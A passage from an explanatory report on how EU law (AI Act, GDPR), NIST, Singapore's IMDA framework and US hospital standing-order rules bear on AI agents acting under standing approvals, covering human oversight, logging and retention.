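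*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in employment, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it "in any particular situation" and stop it. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context.

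Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects the person affected by a decision. In principle, it prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, allowed by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

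Tern's manager can argue that a human did decide. The manager chose the criterion, knew what would happen to anyone who failed it, and can withdraw it at any time. The agent has no discretion over the rule, so a person who read the 300 applications and applied it correctly would reach the same answers. Tired reviewers might do worse, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands.

The wording of Article 14 also helps the manager. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally forbids action on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it. The legislators could have required a human check in every case for job applications too, but they didn't.

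A rejected applicant can reply that no human considered their case. The manager wrote the rule in January and knew nothing about the person who applied in March, whose licence was being reissued after a change of name. The manager also didn't check the fact the rule depends on, so if the agent overlooked a licence on the second page, a sound rule produced a wrong rejection. Every automated system follows rules or goals that some human approved, and if that were enough human involvement, Article 22 would apply to almost nothing.

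The applicant has the better argument on Article 22. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers the relevant data. A manager who never sees the application can't consider that data.

Asking a recruiter to approve every rejection wouldn't necessarily help Tern either. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A recruiter who clicked "approve" on each rejection without reading the application would add little human judgment.

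Article 14 leaves more room for a grant, provided someone monitors its use and can reverse a rejection while the job is still open. *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Tern could also make the grant cover invitations instead of rejections. The agent would automatically invite applicants who clearly hold a licence to the next stage, and a recruiter would read the rest.

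Paying a company's invoice has no comparable effect on a person, so Article 22 is irrelevant to G-17 in ordinary use. The article may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and they were still being negotiated when the AI Act's amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Which agents must keep logs, and for how long?

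The AI Act's logging duties also cover only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device, or if it serves a purpose listed in the act's Annex III, in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

The classification depends on a system's purpose, so acting without approval doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. Tern's screening agent would probably count as high-risk, but the invoice assistant and an ordinary coding agent would not. The act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, though Tern could hardly rely on that exemption while its agent rejects people.

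These duties don't apply yet. As White & Case explain, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. G-17 will have expired before either date.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting monitoring after sale by the provider (the company that supplies the system), and monitoring the system in operation. Article 19, in the firm's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer.

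None of these articles expressly requires a log entry to name the standing grant behind a decision. Tern might keep a log that shows every rejection but not which version of the rule produced it. A regulator could object, because Article 12 also requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. An explicit requirement would be clearer, like the one in Article 12 that logs for remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified each result.

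The GDPR, by contrast, lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as they need it. *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act*, a post on the blog datenschutz notizen, argues that the new duties give organisations a clear justification for keeping such logs for at least six months. However, Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act both allow exceptions to this minimum where data protection law provides otherwise. The minimum also doesn't justify keeping everything for ten years in case someone asks for it.

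Suppose a rejected applicant asks Tern to erase their data after two months. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to defend a legal claim. Once the AI Act's duties apply, Tern could normally keep the required log entries for the six months, and longer if the applicant could still sue for discrimination. Neither exception would justify keeping a photograph that played no part in the decision.

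One record may therefore need several deletion dates. German tax law, for example, requires a firm in Berlin to keep supplier invoices for eight years, but that doesn't justify keeping everything else the assistant read while processing them. If entries in Tern's log can't be deleted, Tern could destroy the encryption key for an applicant's data, as the clinic could for a patient's, but the GDPR has no explicit rule on whether that counts as erasure.

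### What do NIST and Singapore recommend?

NIST, the US standards agency, is still gathering views. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. The draft sets no requirements, and the planned project covers agents inside organisations, not unknown agents from outside.

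The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Two industry coalitions wanted a clear distinction between what the human intended and what the agent did, as reported by Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".)

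In *Back to the Future*, a later NIST blog post, Fisher and Galluzzo take firmer positions. They want each agent to have its own identity and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it, because shared credentials make it hard to establish who acted. They also warn that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approvals should provide. One remedy they mention is an approved "flight plan" for an agent's actions, which is a kind of standing grant.

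Singapore has gone into more detail. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that organisations:

- give each agent a unique identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent
- record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user
- keep its authority narrow, limited in time and non-transferable
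- stop users from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves, and record each delegation
- refuse actions by default when nobody is available to approve them or no approval policy covers them.

The last recommendation is stricter than the decision procedure for G-17, which asks the owner about any payment that no grant covers.

The framework is less consistent on payments. It includes "making payments" in a list of irreversible actions that may need human approval, which would leave little use for G-17. But it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a predefined amount, and suggests letting users set such thresholds.

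One of its case studies resembles G-17. Before each monthly payroll, a human resources director authorises an agent built by the data company Terminal 3. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks and logs any action outside those terms. The director must issue a new authorisation every month, whereas G-17 runs until the end of March.

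Other case studies describe limits on advance approval. Tencent's coding agent can ask again about a suspicious command even if the user has already approved a similar one. The recruitment company X0PA keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection, so its customers couldn't use Tern's grant.

IMDA also recommends checking whether reviewers rarely refuse anything or answer very quickly, since either may mean they have stopped reading the requests. It also advises organisations to make records of agents' failures impossible to delete. This advice is harder to combine with EU law, because some of those records will contain personal data.

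### How do hospitals use standing orders?

US hospitals already work under detailed rules for approval in advance. A standing order lets a nurse start a treatment before a doctor has ordered it for that patient, if the patient meets criteria set beforehand. In *Medicare and Medicaid Programs Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (Federal Register, 2012), the government confirmed that hospitals could use such orders, subject to conditions.

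Those conditions are in section 482.24 of Title 42 of the federal regulations. As reproduced in eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021), the section requires the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy to approve each standing order and review it regularly. The order must follow recognised, evidence-based guidelines. Each time staff use a standing order, the practitioner who ordered the treatment, or another who is responsible for the patient, must promptly authenticate it in the patient's record. The hospital must keep that record for at least five years.

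The official guidelines in *A-0457* (2013) require a standing order to give specific criteria, such as a diagnosis or a patient's condition, so that nurses don't have to make clinical decisions outside their role. The nurse adds the order to the patient's record at the start of treatment or as soon as possible afterwards. The responsible practitioner then authenticates it, but must be free to change it, cancel it or refuse to authenticate it if it wasn't medically necessary. The record must show any such refusal.

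These rules apply whenever a nurse may begin treatment without a specific order from a practitioner, even if the hospital calls the document a "protocol" or an "order set". A menu from which a doctor chooses treatments for one patient is exempt, because the doctor still makes each choice.

| | Hospital standing order | G-17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves the rule? | medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy | the owner |
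| Who checks that a case fits? | usually a nurse | the decision point |
| Who signs off each use afterwards? | a responsible practitioner | nobody |
| When does someone review the rule? | at least once a year | by 31 March 2027, if the owner wants to renew it |
| What can it never cover? | restraint or seclusion of patients | payments that D-3 blocks |

Signature requirements vary with the circumstances. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has said that the timing of paperwork should not delay an effective emergency response. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) allows flu and pneumococcal vaccines to be given without a signed order for each patient, under a policy that physicians have approved and after a check for reasons not to vaccinate.

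The comparison only partly supports standing grants. US regulators accept that a general rule can authorise treating a patient no doctor has yet considered. But a trained person normally checks the patient first, and except for the two vaccines, a practitioner reviews the order afterwards. By then the practitioner can't undo a dose already given, but can stop further doses and identify a badly written rule.

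The design firm could easily add a similar step. Each Friday, the owner would confirm or dispute each of that week's payments, and the system would record the answer beside it. If the owner disputed a payment, the firm would call the supplier and perhaps narrow the grant.
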